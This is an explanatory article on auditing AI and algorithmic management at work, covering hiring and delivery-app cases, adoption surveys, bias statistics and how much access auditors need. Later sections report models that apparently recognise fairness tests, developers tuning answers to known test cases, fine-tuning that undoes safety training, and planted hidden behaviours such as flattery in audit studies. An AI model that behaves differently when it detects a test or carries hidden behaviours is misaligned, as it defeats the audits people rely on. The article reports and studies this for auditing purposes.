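# Expert auditing of AI systems at work: how transparency lets outsiders judge the risks

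## What AI decides at work and why it is hard to inspect

Algorithmic management is the use of software, including AI, to fully or partly automate tasks managers used to do: assigning work, monitoring it, evaluating it, setting pay and disciplining people. Employers also use hiring tools that score, rank or filter applicants. Outside companies, called vendors, build much of this software, so employers often act on scores from programs they did not write. The person being scored usually sees only the outcome. One way to find out more is an audit, in which someone with the right skills and some access to the system examines it against stated questions and reports the findings.

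### From data to consequence

Eightfold AI sells a hiring tool that gives each applicant a "match score" from zero to five. According to Gizmodo's *Job Seekers Want to Know What the Hell Is Going On*, the score draws on the job posting, the skills the employer wants, the application and in some cases LinkedIn, and it helps predict how well the candidate matches the position. Bloomberg Government's *Eightfold AI Sued Over ‘Hidden’ Reports on Job Applicants* (2026) lists Bayer, Chevron and Microsoft among the customers. In January 2026 two job seekers, Kistler and Bhaumik, sued the company. Their complaint, *Kistler et al. v. Eightfold AI Inc* (2026), alleges that it collects sensitive and often inaccurate information about applicants without their knowledge. According to the case summary in Akin Gump's *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use* (2026), the plaintiffs also allege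 that the tool labels people "team player" or "introvert" before a human reads the application. If these allegations are true, a wrong entry in the data can lower an applicant's score, a recruiter who starts at the top of the list may never reach that applicant, and the applicant can't correct the entry because they don't know it exists.

The other example is the delivery app run by Foodinho, an Italian company in the Glovo group. Its "excellency system" scored riders on how many jobs they accepted, finished on time or rejected, according to Hodge's *Italian DPA cites biased tech in $3.1M GDPR fine*. Riders with high scores chose first from the delivery slots, which were usually an hour long, and low scorers got none when the slots ran out, according to Inside Privacy's *Italian Supervisory Authority Fines Foodinho Over Its Use of Performance Management Algorithms*. A second algorithm, "Jarvis",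 then assigned the orders. In June 2021 the Italian data protection authority, the Garante, issued an order against Foodinho and fined it €2.6 million, according to the Garante's *Abstract of Italian SA's order as issued against Foodinho S.r.l*. In November 2024 it fined the company another €5 million for unlawfully processing the data of more than 35,000 couriers. Eurofound's *Italy privacy authority fines Foodinho 5 million euro for rider data breaches* (2024) notes that the Garante objected, among other practices, to the company sending couriers a standardised message when it blocked or deactivated their accounts.

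A hiring tool judges an applicant once, while a delivery app makes many small decisions about the same rider. Together, those decisions can cost the rider a week's income, but an auditor who checks them one at a time could find nothing wrong with any of them.

### How common these systems are

The broadest figures come from a survey by the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries. Between June and August 2024, mid-level managers at 6,047 firms in six countries answered questions about workplaces of 20 or more people (Stan 2026, *The AI Act may not reach most workplace surveillance*). The questions covered 15 uses of software, of which four instruct workers, seven monitor them and four evaluate them. Milanez, Lemmens and Ruggiu (2025) published the results in *Algorithmic management in the workplace*. The figures below come from the OECD's follow-up policy brief, *How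 widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?*, except those on sanctions, which come from Stan.

| Share of firms using | United States | France, Germany, Italy and Spain | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one tool | 90% | 79% | 40% |
| Tools that instruct workers | about 90% | 69% | 25% |
| Tools that monitor workers | about 90% | 67% | 32% |
| Tools that evaluate workers | about 90% | 35% | 11% |
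| Software that sanctions poor performance | 67% | 4% | 1% |

The OECD attributes the high totals in the top row to its broad definition, which includes software that merely collects data about workers. The totals therefore don't distinguish a firm that uses a program to draw up the rota from one that scores the tone of phone calls and penalises low scorers. The bottom row covers the uses that matter for pay and dismissal, and there the United States differs greatly from the other countries. Stan adds that most of the tools are not AI, so the EU's AI Act, which regulates AI systems according to their risk, may not cover them.

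Managers who use the tools don't always understand them. In the OECD survey, 27% of these managers said they could not follow the logic of the tools' decisions or recommendations, and 28% said it was unclear who is accountable when a decision is wrong. Yet 60% said the tools improved their own decisions, perhaps because they got more information, faster. But a manager who cannot follow a recommendation may struggle to judge whether it was good, and the survey included no independent check of this. Nearly 90% said their firm had at least one safeguard, such as written guidelines or regular audits of the software. The OECD wants more research on whether such safeguards work.

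Surveys of workers give lower figures than the OECD's 79%. *Algorithmic management in European workplaces* (2026), by Eurofound, the EU agency that studies working conditions, reports that in 2024, 19% of EU employees said software tracks their performance, 18% that it assigns their tasks and 10% that it sets their hours. The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service, asked a similar question in 2024 and 2025. Its *Digital monitoring, algorithmic management and the platformisation of work in the EU* (2025) gives a higher figure for scheduling, 24%, and 21% for tasks. The gap is partly because a firm counts as an adopter even if it uses one tool on only a few people. Workers may also underreport the software because they don't know about all of it.

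The newest European figures, from October 2026, come from a Eurobarometer survey of small and medium-sized firms and those one size up. The Brussels Times' *EU firms embrace AI tools, but trust in workforce decisions falters* (2026) reports that 42% said they use AI or algorithmic management, and that 36% of these users apply it to monitoring performance and productivity. It also reports that 49% said they do not trust it for decisions about staff. The firms described only 2% of decisions as fully automated, but this figure can understate the influence of AI. If a recruiter opens only the top twenty applications on a ranked list, the decision presumably counts as human, even though the ranking excluded everyone else.

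### What an auditor looks for

Discrimination is the risk with the most settled measures. Auditors calculate each group's selection rate, which is the share of its applicants whom a tool advances, and divide one group's rate by another's to get an impact ratio. A rule that looks neutral can still produce a gap between groups. *Inside the black box*, from the German political foundation Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung, gives the example of an attendance score that marks down workers with care responsibilities. Managers' impressions are little help in judging bias. In the OECD survey, American managers commonly thought that the tools reduced bias, while European and Japanese managers were more likely to see no effect or an increase.

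Scores can also be wrong, or unstable, so that the same work earns a different number on a different day. Both are concerns in call centres. Pannini and Benassi (2026), in *AI Now Scores Every Call, and Workers Cannot See the Rules*, surveyed British telecoms and finance call centres, where 81.3% of respondents face constant voice recording, typically with software that rates the sentiment of the call. Workers reported unexplained drops in their scores and feared that their tone or accent counted against them. They cannot tell whether a drop is an error or a fair mark, which is a reason to have somebody else check.

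Unfair pay and dismissal are a separate risk because of the money at stake. Union representatives told Pannini and Benassi that sentiment scores can change variable pay by up to 40%. Even if a score is accurate, the rule that turns it into pay or dismissal can be unreasonable, so an auditor has to examine the rule as well as the model.

Excessive monitoring is clearest among people who find work through online platforms. Three-quarters of those surveyed for Eurofound's *Algorithmic control* reported constant time tracking, and half reported screen surveillance. Tea Jarc of the European Trade Union Confederation told Euronews (2025) that some systems collect data they should not, such as data on mental health.

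The last risk is to health, through pace and stress. Bowdler's (2025) review found that quantitative studies of platform work consistently link algorithmic management to time pressure and stress. Findings from ordinary workplaces are more mixed. Eurofound found that employees in strained jobs whose performance is monitored by a program report more exhaustion and more conflict between work and family than the strain and the monitoring would separately predict, but that automated scheduling slightly reduced the effects of strain. Surveys of this kind cannot establish cause, because employers may install monitoring in jobs that were already hard. Gonzalez Vazquez, Fernandez Macias and colleagues (2025) found that some forms of monitoring and management had no significant link to working conditions. Conditions were generally worse under the fullest form, which covers about 2% of EU workers.

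Health risks are also the ones a narrow audit is most likely to miss. Aloisi and De Stefano (2026) point out in *Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table* that a system can satisfy every data protection rule and still set unreasonable targets. An auditor who checks only whether the company handled personal data lawfully would pass such a system.

### Three sources of opacity

In *How the machine 'thinks'* (2016), the sociologist Jenna Burrell distinguished three reasons why the people affected by an AI system can't inspect it. These reasons call for different remedies.

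One reason these systems are hard to inspect is secrecy. Companies keep them secret to protect them from competitors or to stop people gaming them, and sometimes to avoid scrutiny. Another reason is a lack of technical knowledge. Most people cannot read code, so they would learn nothing from it if a company published it. The third reason is the complexity of the model. A machine-learning model derives its rules from data, often weighing thousands of features at once, and the result need not correspond to any reason a person would give. Even an engineer with the full code and all the parameters may be unable to explain in ordinary terms why one applicant got a 2 and another a 4.

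Access removes only secrecy. That may have been most of the problem with Foodinho's score, since a patient person with the formula could work through it by hand, using the numbers of jobs accepted, finished and rejected. Expertise makes up for a lack of technical knowledge, but it is in short supply. Jarc said that many unions have neither the expertise nor the capacity to take on algorithms. Managers can lack technical knowledge too. Many of the 27% who cannot follow their tools work at firms that pay for the software, though a vendor's secrecy may also be part of the problem.

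Explanation methods try to make complex models easier to understand by estimating, for instance, which inputs pushed a score up or down. They are usually post-hoc, meaning they compute an explanation separately afterwards instead of reading it directly from the model, so the explanation can be wrong. Where no good description exists, Privacy International's *Transparency and explainability for algorithmic decisions at work* asks companies to admit it, explain how they built and monitor the tool, and, if necessary, show similar inputs that lead to different outputs. An expert can also test the system from outside without examining the model's internals, which avoids the complexity but shows only what the system does, not why.

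Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung notes that the largest models are too large and change too often for anyone to inspect fully or replicate, so an expert's findings may be out of date within a month.

### Transparency, explainability and audit

People use the terms transparency, explainability and audit loosely, but a company can offer any one of them without the others. Transparency means disclosing that the employer uses a system, what data it takes, how it was built and tested, and what it decides. Explainability is the degree to which a person can learn why a model produced a given output. An audit is a test of the system and a report of the findings.

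Suppose a courier's score has fallen. Transparency means the company tells all couriers that a score exists and that late deliveries lower it. Explainability would let this courier learn which deliveries lowered the score, and on what date. Privacy International wants reasons at that level of detail, such as how many deliveries the company expected on a given day and how many the courier made. Neither transparency nor explainability would reveal whether the score treats couriers in hilly districts unfairly, because no single courier has the data to see it. Finding that out requires an audit, which may show that the system is sound on average but leave this courier's complaint unresolved.

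Disclosure can also be empty. Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung borrows the term "transparency theatre" for reports that contain only high-level summaries, which nobody outside can check.

### Who the experts are

Regulators have the strongest powers. For its later Foodinho case, the Garante sent in a specialised unit of Italy's financial police to gather documents and open databases. The unit spent two days there in December 2022 and two more around the end of February 2023, according to the decision (Garante, 2024). Another inspection followed that July. EDRi's *Italian DPA’s €5M fine against Glovo marks milestone for workers’ rights* argues that other countries where Glovo operates can use the decision without repeating the investigation.

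Paid auditors work for the vendor or the employer. If the company agrees to give them privileged access, the work is a cooperative audit. The obvious worry is that the client pays them. Academics sometimes get such access, but they and journalists often have only outside access, which lets them see or choose inputs and observe outputs. Court experts examine a system for a judge or a party to a lawsuit, and confidentiality orders may keep what they see from the public. Worker representatives can also choose their own expert, and in some countries they have a legal right to do so. Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung would also include workers in the testing, arguing that they know about harms a data scientist would not think to look for.

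Opinion divides four ways on which of these people should see what, and whose evidence should count. Some would judge a system by its outcomes, arguing that unequal results are visible without opening the model. Others reply that results alone can't locate a fault, and want experts to have access to the code, the parameters and the internal workings. They disagree with the first group partly over whether explanations of a model are reliable enough to be worth the trouble. A third, more practical camp would have an independent auditor inspect the system and everyone else rely on the verdict. That approach depends on what a passed audit proves and on whether publishing the results protects applicants. A fourth camp would give the information to workers themselves, who have the most reason to use it, provided they are able to.

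## The case for judging a system by its outcomes

People who would judge a system by its outcomes start from the fact that an applicant rejected by a hiring tool loses the job, regardless of the tool's code or the vendor's intentions. An auditor can submit applications and record the results to find out whether the tool rejects women far more often than men, or scores the same person differently on different days, without first understanding the model. The results also show how the tool in use behaves, which may differ from what its design document describes.

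### How much access an audit needs

In *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, Cen and Alur (2024) reach a similar position by going through what a company could show an auditor and asking what each item would prove. Training data can raise suspicion, for instance if few women appear in it, but developers can build very different models from the same data. The same is true of the training procedure. An auditor who sees the model's architecture without its learned parameters may find out that a tool sorts applicants by job category before scoring them, but not what scores it gives. That leaves the trained model, and the lightest way to examine it is outside access, usually called black-box access. Cen and Alur compare this to crash-testing a car and conclude that it is the minimum for an informative audit.

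Some audits fall short of that minimum. Brookings' *Auditing employment algorithms for discrimination* describes one in which the firm ORCAA read the documentation for a single assessment sold by HireVue. ORCAA did not analyse HireVue's data or run its models, but concluded that the assessment met the legal standard on discrimination.

Outside access also has practical advantages. The company keeps its code and training data private. The auditor can test a tool on fictitious applicants before any employer uses it, and can reuse the test after the vendor replaces the model, as long as the inputs and outputs keep their form. Software will also answer thousands of test applications, while a company's recruiters would need weeks and could behave better than usual because they knew about the test. Cen and Alur overstate the case when they call the results "guaranteed to be faithful" to how the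 system behaves in practice. In their closing discussion, they list ensuring that the evidence matches the deployed system as an open problem, and recent tests of language models, described below, give more reason for doubt.

Cen and Alur concede that outside tests can't show what the developers intended, which matters in much of US law, or whether the developers followed good practice. The tests don't necessarily show whether the system made a mistake in one person's case, and they may not show the vendor how to repair a fault. Cen and Alur would therefore grant more access when the question requires it. But they doubt that an auditor needs it to assess differences in selection rates, because those can be measured from outside.

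### Measuring a gap

The counting starts with two formulas:

selection rate = applicants selected ÷ applicants

impact ratio = a group's selection rate ÷ the selection rate of the most selected group

Suppose a tool advances 38 of 100 women and 50 of 100 men. The women's impact ratio is their selection rate divided by the men's, or 0.38 ÷ 0.50 = 0.76. That is below the four-fifths rule's threshold of 0.8, the US rule of thumb for adverse impact.

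But with only 100 people in each group, the gap could be luck. The two-sample z-test measures how large it is compared with the differences that chance would produce:

z = (p₁ − p₂) ÷ √[ p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂) ]

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two groups' selection rates, n₁ and n₂ are their numbers of applicants, and p is the selection rate of both groups together. In the example, p is 88 ÷ 200 = 0.44, the square root is about 0.070, and z is −0.12 ÷ 0.070, or about −1.71. By convention, a gap is statistically significant when z lies beyond ±1.96, which would happen about one time in twenty if the tool treated the groups alike. So this tool fails the four-fifths rule, but the gap is not statistically significant. With 1,000 applicants in each group and the same selection rates, the ratio is still 0.76 but z is about −5.4, so chance is no longer a believable explanation for the gap.

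The two measures can also disagree the other way. If a tool advances 4,800 of 10,000 women and 5,000 of 10,000 men, the ratio is a comfortable 0.96, but z is about −2.8, so the gap is small but real. An auditor needs the ratio to judge the size of a gap and z to judge how sure one can be that it exists.

Cen and Alur point out that if the auditor presumes a tool complies until the data show otherwise, an employer does best by handing over as little data as possible. Suppose the true selection rates are 38% and 50%. An audit with 100 applicants in each group would find a significant gap only about 40% of the time, and the employer would pass the rest of the time. If the auditor instead presumes that the tool does not comply until the employer proves it does, the employer has a heavy burden. Even if the tool advanced 50 of 100 people in each group, the 95% confidence interval for the impact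 ratio would run from about 0.76 to 1.32, so the employer could not rule out a true ratio below 0.8. Small audits can't settle much under either presumption, and a finding of "no significant difference" in one is weak evidence of fairness.

*Mitigating Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* (Raghavan, Barocas and colleagues, 2019) traces the four-fifths rule to the Uniform Guidelines on employee selection, which the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) adopted in 1978. Under US law, an employer whose ratio falls below four-fifths can defend the selection procedure by showing that it is valid, meaning that it reveals something about how well people will do the job, and that the business needs it. The employer can still lose if the plaintiff produces an alternative that has less adverse impact and would have cost little more. The rule also shaped the hiring assessment industry, and three of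 the 19 vendors whose websites Raghavan and colleagues looked at in April 2019 referred to it by name.

The Guidelines are losing official support. A June 2026 Justice Department opinion found their approach to adverse impact inconsistent with Title VII, the federal law against job discrimination, according to the law firm NT Lakis, and the federal personnel office then removed its references to them. The EEOC plans to rescind its own interpretive part. The National Law Review reports that the commission's agenda projected a final rule for November 2026, effective January 2027, and that other agencies could keep using the Guidelines. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the proposal went to the White House for review. A repeal would not change Title VII, but it would reduce official backing for drawing the line at 0.8, and employers might have less reason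 to check.

### Testing real decisions

The most direct test design uses decisions that the tool has already made. The auditor picks a tool, a job and a period, and obtains the record of everyone who applied. The auditor then notes whom the tool advanced, sorts the applicants into groups, and calculates the ratios and z. The applicants are real people, and the employer used the scores.

However, the claim that outcome testing requires little access is only half true. An auditor can do without the code but still needs the employer's records, because a rejected applicant knows only their own outcome. Brookings says that proving discrimination in court would often require hiring data on many candidates, and that auditors need unrestricted access to some combination of the data, the code and the models. An employer who chooses which months of records to hand over can choose favourable ones, and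 Brookings advises auditors not to assume good faith.

Sorting people into groups is hard because many employers never ask applicants for their race, and applicants may decline to answer. An auditor could guess from names, but some guesses would be wrong. New York City's rules for bias audits forbid such guesses, as Cen and Alur explain, so people with no recorded group drop out of the analysis. Losing them can change the audit's conclusion. If only a tenth of the applicants in the larger example above had stated their sex, the auditor would be back to 100 in each group, and z would shrink from −5.4 to −1.7 even though the tool had done the same thing. Worse, the ratio itself would be wrong if people who decline to answer fare differently from those who answer.

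Demographic data are also getting scarcer in the United States. In December 2026, the EEOC voted to scrap a rule from 1966 under which large companies had to file annual reports on the sex, race and ethnicity of their staff, according to NPR's *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race* (2026). The reports covered employees, not applicants, so nobody could calculate selection rates from them, but the commission used them to look for signs of discrimination.

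The auditor then has to decide which groups to compare. The impact ratio divides each group's selection rate by that of the group with the highest rate, which may be tiny. If five people from a small group apply and the tool advances four, their selection rate is 80%, and a group of 1,000 with a rate of 50% has an impact ratio of 0.63. The problem disappears if the auditor leaves out the small group.

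Pooling different jobs can mislead even more. Suppose a tool advances 80% of applicants for warehouse jobs and 20% of applicants for office jobs, with no difference between men and women in either. If 80 of 100 men apply to the warehouse and 80 of 100 women apply to the office, the tool advances 68 men and 32 women. The pooled ratio is 0.47, even though men and women who applied for the same job had the same chance. Pooling can just as easily hide a real gap. Reporting each job separately avoids this, but it splits the data into smaller groups, whose results are again more likely to reflect luck.

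### Matched applications

Real applicants differ in experience and education as well as in race and sex, so a gap in decisions may come from any of these. Auditors can avoid this problem by inventing applicants who differ in only one trait. The method is much older than hiring software. *Algorithmic Auditing and Social Justice* (Vecchione, Barocas and Levy, 2021) traces it to work by civic groups and researchers in the 1940s and 1950s. In the 1970s, the US housing department paid for large studies in which real people went looking for homes to see how landlords and sellers treated them. Later researchers switched to letters and résumés. In the best-known experiment, from 2004, the economists Bertrand and Mullainathan answered more than 1,300 job advertisements with invented résumés, and those with distinctively white names received 50% more callbacks.

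In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) tested language models as recruiters. They took about 6,000 real advertisements for entry-level jobs in the United States and wrote four pairs of applicant profiles for each. The profiles in each pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, and differed only in the name, one distinctively Black and one distinctively white. They told each of 14 models to act as a hiring manager and to answer yes or no to a phone interview for each profile separately. This gave 24,024 pairs per model. A second test, on 13 of the models, compared male and female names in 48,048 pairs.

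A pair in which both applicants get the same answer contributes nothing to the gap. Gao and colleagues therefore counted b, the pairs in which only the white applicant got a yes, and c, the pairs in which only the Black applicant did. The gap in callback rates is (b − c) divided by the number of pairs. Because the two profiles in a pair are not independent, the z-test above doesn't suit the data, and they used McNemar's test for pairs:

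χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² ÷ (b + c)

For GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, b was 953 and c was 443. The gap is 510 ÷ 24,024, or 2.12 percentage points in favour of white names, and χ² is about 186, far above the 3.84 needed for significance at the 5% level. Every later model had either no significant racial gap or a gap in favour of Black names. The table shows half of the models, and its last column is calculated from the published values of b and c.

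| Model | White minus Black callbacks (points) | Male minus female callbacks (points) | Black–white pairs with different answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | +2.12 | +1.92 | 5.8% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | −0.35 (not significant) | −5.80 | 9.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | −0.61 | −1.85 | 3.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −3.01 | −0.84 | 15.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | −1.04 | −2.12 | 9.2% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | −0.14 (not significant) | +0.11 (not significant) | 7.4% |
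| GLM-5.1 | −1.60 | −0.67 | 5.9% |

Most of these gaps would easily pass the four-fifths rule. GPT-3.5-turbo said yes to 91% of applicants, so its impact ratio for Black names is about 0.98. But the same figures mean it rejected applicants with Black names about a quarter more often than those with white names. Only Claude 3 Haiku's gender gap fails the rule, because men's callback rate was roughly 0.79 of women's.

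The trend over time is less certain than the individual gaps, because GPT-3.5-turbo is the only model from 2023. Gao and colleagues think newer methods of training models to behave acceptably explain the reversal, but they did not test this. Some of the data are also odd. GPT-oss-120b, for instance, answered yes for 13% of applicants in the race test and 45% in the gender test, and Gao and colleagues do not explain why. The tests also used bare models with a short instruction, while a vendor's hiring tool adds its own instructions, data and cut-off scores, any of which could change the result.

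An audit's result also depends on which output it measures. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) turned each of 2,484 anonymised résumés into twelve versions, one for each combination of two genders and six ethnic groups, with identical work history, education and skills. Five models, most of them older, then estimated salaries in two roles, as an ordinary recruiter and as a senior personnel expert. In all ten combinations of model and role, the average estimate was higher for the male versions, by between 0.98% and 2.82%. As a recruiter, GPT-4o-mini estimated men's salaries $899 higher on average, although it had called back women more often in Gao and colleagues' test. An auditor who looked only at its callbacks would report a bias in favour of women and miss the pay gap in favour of men.

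The salary gap is harder to interpret because the male and female résumés also used different adjectives, such as "decisive" for men and "empathetic" for women. To separate the two influences, Keita and colleagues gave the male and female versions of 300 résumés the same adjectives. Where they could detect an effect of the name, title and pronouns, it accounted for roughly a third to three fifths of the gap. The rest came from the wording, which real applicants of either sex could change.

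A more basic worry is that a model may respond to the test itself. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) sent five newer models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, 40,726 requests about applicants for jobs, loans and emergency care. When the same profile appeared under four names side by side, the models ranked all four equal every time. When asked in an open question what such a request was for, the models answered 89% of the time that it was a test of fairness or bias. They may have ranked the names equal because they recognised the test. However, they also tied every set in which only a hobby or a neighbourhood differed, so perhaps they tie any applications that are otherwise identical. Vohra and Ravikiran could not separate the two explanations. Under either one, the ties are little evidence of how a model ranks applicants who differ in quality, as real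 ones do.

So they also disguised the test by mixing strong and weak profiles and rotating the names among them. Across all the formats, none of their 36 planned comparisons between groups remained significant after they corrected for multiple comparisons. Applicants listed first in the request gained 0.11 of a rank, an effect about as large as any demographic one. The evidence against a racial gap is strongest for hiring, where they had enough data to rule out a ranking penalty as large as one reported in an earlier study of charitable aid. They could not rule out a penalty of that size for loans or emergency care. Still, they used only 12 basic profiles for each of the three areas, and names were the only sign of race.

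They advise testing in several formats and planting a known bias in the data to check that the method finds it. They also advise checking that each group got equally good applications, because they made that mistake themselves. A reworded instruction seemed to reverse the racial gap, until they noticed that the Black names in that part of the test had weaker applications. Gao and colleagues showed each model one profile at a time and never its twin, which avoids the most obvious sign of a test, but short, uniform profiles could still look artificial.

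Most matched tests of hiring also stop before the job offer. Vecchione and colleagues cite a review of more than 100 such studies, of which only 13 followed applicants that far. The review found substantial further discrimination after the callback, so even if a tool produces a balanced shortlist, the interviews that follow can undo that balance.

### Stability tests

A score that measures something about a person shouldn't depend on whether the résumé is a PDF. Stability tests make such irrelevant changes and see whether the score moves. They need no demographic data, which removes one of the main obstacles to testing real decisions. Rhea, Markey and colleagues (2022), in *An External Stability Audit Framework to Test the Validity of Personality Prediction*, ran one between November 2020 and September 2021 on Humantic AI and Crystal, two products that inferred applicants' personality from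 their résumés and online profiles. Their method had eight steps:

1. They described how employers use the tools, what goes in, and what comes out, which was a set of scores for traits such as "dominance" and "steadiness".
2. They wrote down what the vendors take for granted, for example that a score from a résumé is comparable with one from LinkedIn.
3. They turned these assumptions into conditions they could vary: file format, source, the presence of a LinkedIn link, and time.
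4. They recruited 94 graduate students, of whom 89 supplied résumés and 92 LinkedIn profiles.
5. They made versions of each résumé that differed, as far as possible, in one condition.
6. They set a pass mark. The scores from two versions had to have a correlation of at least 0.90, and preferably 0.95, which are established standards for psychological tests used to make decisions about individuals.
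7. They bought ordinary subscriptions, for about $3,000 in total, and submitted the files.
8. They compared the scores, condition by condition.

A correlation of 1 means both versions rank the applicants in the same order, and 0 means the two rankings are unrelated. The ranges below cover the different traits.

| What changed | Crystal | Humantic AI |
|---|---|---|
| File format | 0.82 to 0.92 | above 0.98 |
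| Résumé or LinkedIn profile | 0.23 to 0.53 | −0.31 to 0.30 (27 people) |
| LinkedIn link added to the résumé | not tested | 0.08 to 0.69 |
| Same résumé about a month later | identical scores | above 0.96 |
| LinkedIn profile 7 to 10 months later | 0.53 to 0.87 | 0.23 to 0.77 |

The second row is the most damaging because both products let employers rank people scored from résumés against people scored from LinkedIn, yet the same person's scores from the two sources barely matched. The last row is easier to excuse because people edit their profiles, although their personalities presumably hadn't changed much in under a year.

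Rhea and colleagues also learned something about how Humantic AI worked without seeing its internals. They submitted a document containing an email address and a LinkedIn link, then an otherwise blank document with only the email address. Both got the same personality score because the system had stored the connection between the address and the LinkedIn profile, and it scored the profile whenever the address appeared. Outside access can therefore reveal something about a system's mechanisms, though in this case it took a lucky observation and some clever follow-up.

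The audit has limits that come with working from outside. Humantic AI noticed the audit after a week and offered to cooperate. The researchers declined in order to stay independent, so they gave up possible access to the data and parameters, and they couldn't rule out that the company changed its system in response. All 94 students in the audit studied technical subjects at one university. The researchers tested personality scores but not the "match scores" that employers use to rank candidates, so the audit doesn't show how many people would have lost an interview.

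### What equal selection rates can hide

Comparing groups can miss a fault, as Crystal's scores show. When the file format changed, a few students' steadiness scores doubled from about 30 to about 60, or halved. The median for the whole sample hardly moved, because some scores rose and others fell. Similarly, GPT-5.4-mini had no significant racial gap in Gao and colleagues' test, but it gave the two names different answers in 7.4% of pairs. Some of these differences may be noise, since a model can give different answers to the same question, but an applicant rejected because of noise is hardly treated better than one rejected because of a name.

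A tool that picked applicants at random would be useless, yet its impact ratio would be close to 1 in any large sample. To show that a tool is valid, the auditor has to compare its scores with later performance at work, but employers have performance data only for the people they hired.

Someone who judges by outcomes can reply that instability and inaccuracy are outcomes too, so auditors should measure more outcomes. This reply works for those two faults, and the stability audit is an example of such measurement. It works less well for a courier app that sets an exhausting pace for everybody. Treating couriers equally doesn't make the pace less harmful, and the damage to their health appears months later, in records that the app doesn't produce. The reply fails for some privacy violations, because a system can collect data on workers' health and never use them, which leaves its outputs unchanged.

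### From a gap to its cause

The tool discussed earlier advanced 380 of 1,000 women and 500 of 1,000 men. This gap could have several causes. The model might penalise career breaks. It might have learned from past ratings in which managers undervalued women. The employer might have set the cut-off score so high that a small difference in scores excludes many more women than men. Or the advertisement might have drawn women with less experience, in which case the tool may be measuring a real difference that arose elsewhere. Each cause needs a different fix, and fixing the last may not involve the tool at all.

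Outside tests can narrow the list of possible causes. An auditor who can submit applications can add a career break to half of them and see whether the scores fall, much as Keita and colleagues separated names from adjectives. This works when somebody has guessed the cause. No auditor can try every combination of features, so people who want to see inside the system hope that explanation methods will suggest where to look.

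Even after finding the feature, an auditor may not know how to fix the problem. If the vendor removes career breaks from the data, the model may pick up the same information from employment dates or age, and its predictions may become less accurate. This matters for plaintiffs, who under the legal test that Raghavan and colleagues describe may have to name an alternative procedure with less adverse impact and little extra cost. An expert with the training data and the code could build that alternative and measure its adverse impact and cost, while an outsider can only propose it and ask the vendor to try it.

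## The case for letting experts see inside the system

An auditor who can't see inside a hiring tool can test whether it penalises career breaks, but somebody has to suspect the penalty first. An auditor with the model's parameters and training data can look for the penalty directly, and may find others that nobody suspected. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argues that rigorous audits need this inside access, usually called white-box access, as well as the documents and data behind the model. The paper is mainly about large general-purpose models, so some of its points fit hiring tools better than others.

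### What outside tests miss

The main problem is that an auditor cannot try every possible résumé, so the results depend on which few thousand the auditor picks. The auditor will probably miss a fault that only an unusual combination of words triggers. Queries can reveal faults, but they cannot prove that there are none.

Outside tests also examine the product only as a whole. A hiring tool might contain a program that extracts dates from the résumé, a model that scores the result, and a filter that removes applicants without a work permit. If an applicant scores badly because the program extracted the wrong date, an outsider sees only the bad score.

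Casper and colleagues add that a system can pass simple statistical tests for discrimination while its reasoning remains biased. A developer who knows the test can also adjust the model's answers on the test cases without fixing the underlying fault. Testing a system only from the outside gives even honest developers little help with repairs, because it mostly produces failed examples to train on, and that training may not remove the cause of the failures.

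This is consistent with Cen and Alur's view that an auditor can measure a gap in selection rates from outside the system. The disagreement is over how much an auditor should be able to find out beyond that.

### From outputs to documents

Casper and colleagues distinguish several kinds of access. The hiring examples in the last column are illustrations.

| What the auditor gets | What the auditor can do | Possible finding about a hiring tool |
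|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | Choose inputs and compare results | Women score lower than men |
| Some internals | See, for instance, the probability behind each answer | Many rejections were nearly acceptances |
| All internals | Examine parameters, activations and gradients | The score depends heavily on gaps between jobs |
| Fine-tuning | Train the model further and see what changes | Stereotypes that the developer trained away return after a few new examples |
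| Documents and data | Read the code, training data, design records, internal tests and details of use | The training data came from managers who underrated women |

Activations are the numbers a neural network computes between input and output. A gradient is the rate at which the output changes when an earlier number, such as an input or activation, changes. Auditors with access to gradients can search systematically for inputs that make a system fail, which is why most attacks on image-recognition models use gradients. This search is harder with text because nobody can change a word by a tiny amount, but researchers first computed some of the most effective attacks on closed language models, such as GPT-4, using open models.

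Access to a model's internals can also help show that a fault is absent. Casper and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that might flatter its users' political views. If no classifier can predict from the chatbot's activations whether a user is liberal or conservative, that is better evidence against the fault than any number of harmless conversations. The same reasoning applies to an applicant's sex. But if a classifier can predict sex from the activations, that doesn't prove the model is biased, because a model can carry that information without using it in the score.

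Fine-tuning matters mostly for hiring tools built on language models, because it can bring back behaviour that developers trained the model to avoid, whereas a simple scoring formula has no suppressed behaviour. Casper and colleagues cite studies in which fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples undid nearly all of that training.

An auditor of a hiring tool may learn more from documents and data than from the parameters. The parameters of the tool from the last section could show a penalty for career breaks. But the auditor would need the training data, the employer's settings and the applicant records to check the other possible causes of the tool's gap between women and men.

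### Whether internals help in practice

Recent experiments give mixed support to the claim that access to a model's internals helps auditors. In *AuditBench* (2026), researchers gave language models hidden behaviours, such as flattery or self-promotion, and had an AI agent investigate each model with different tools. On one group of models, tools that read the internals raised the agent's average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On another group they made almost no difference, and even at their best they did worse than the strongest tools that used only outputs.

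Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, planted one flaw in each of 24 models that predict how stroke patients will fare. GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, audited them and could only submit invented patients and read the predictions. It found the flaw in 69 of 72 attempts. Also giving it the parameters of two small neural networks hardly improved the accuracy of its description of them.

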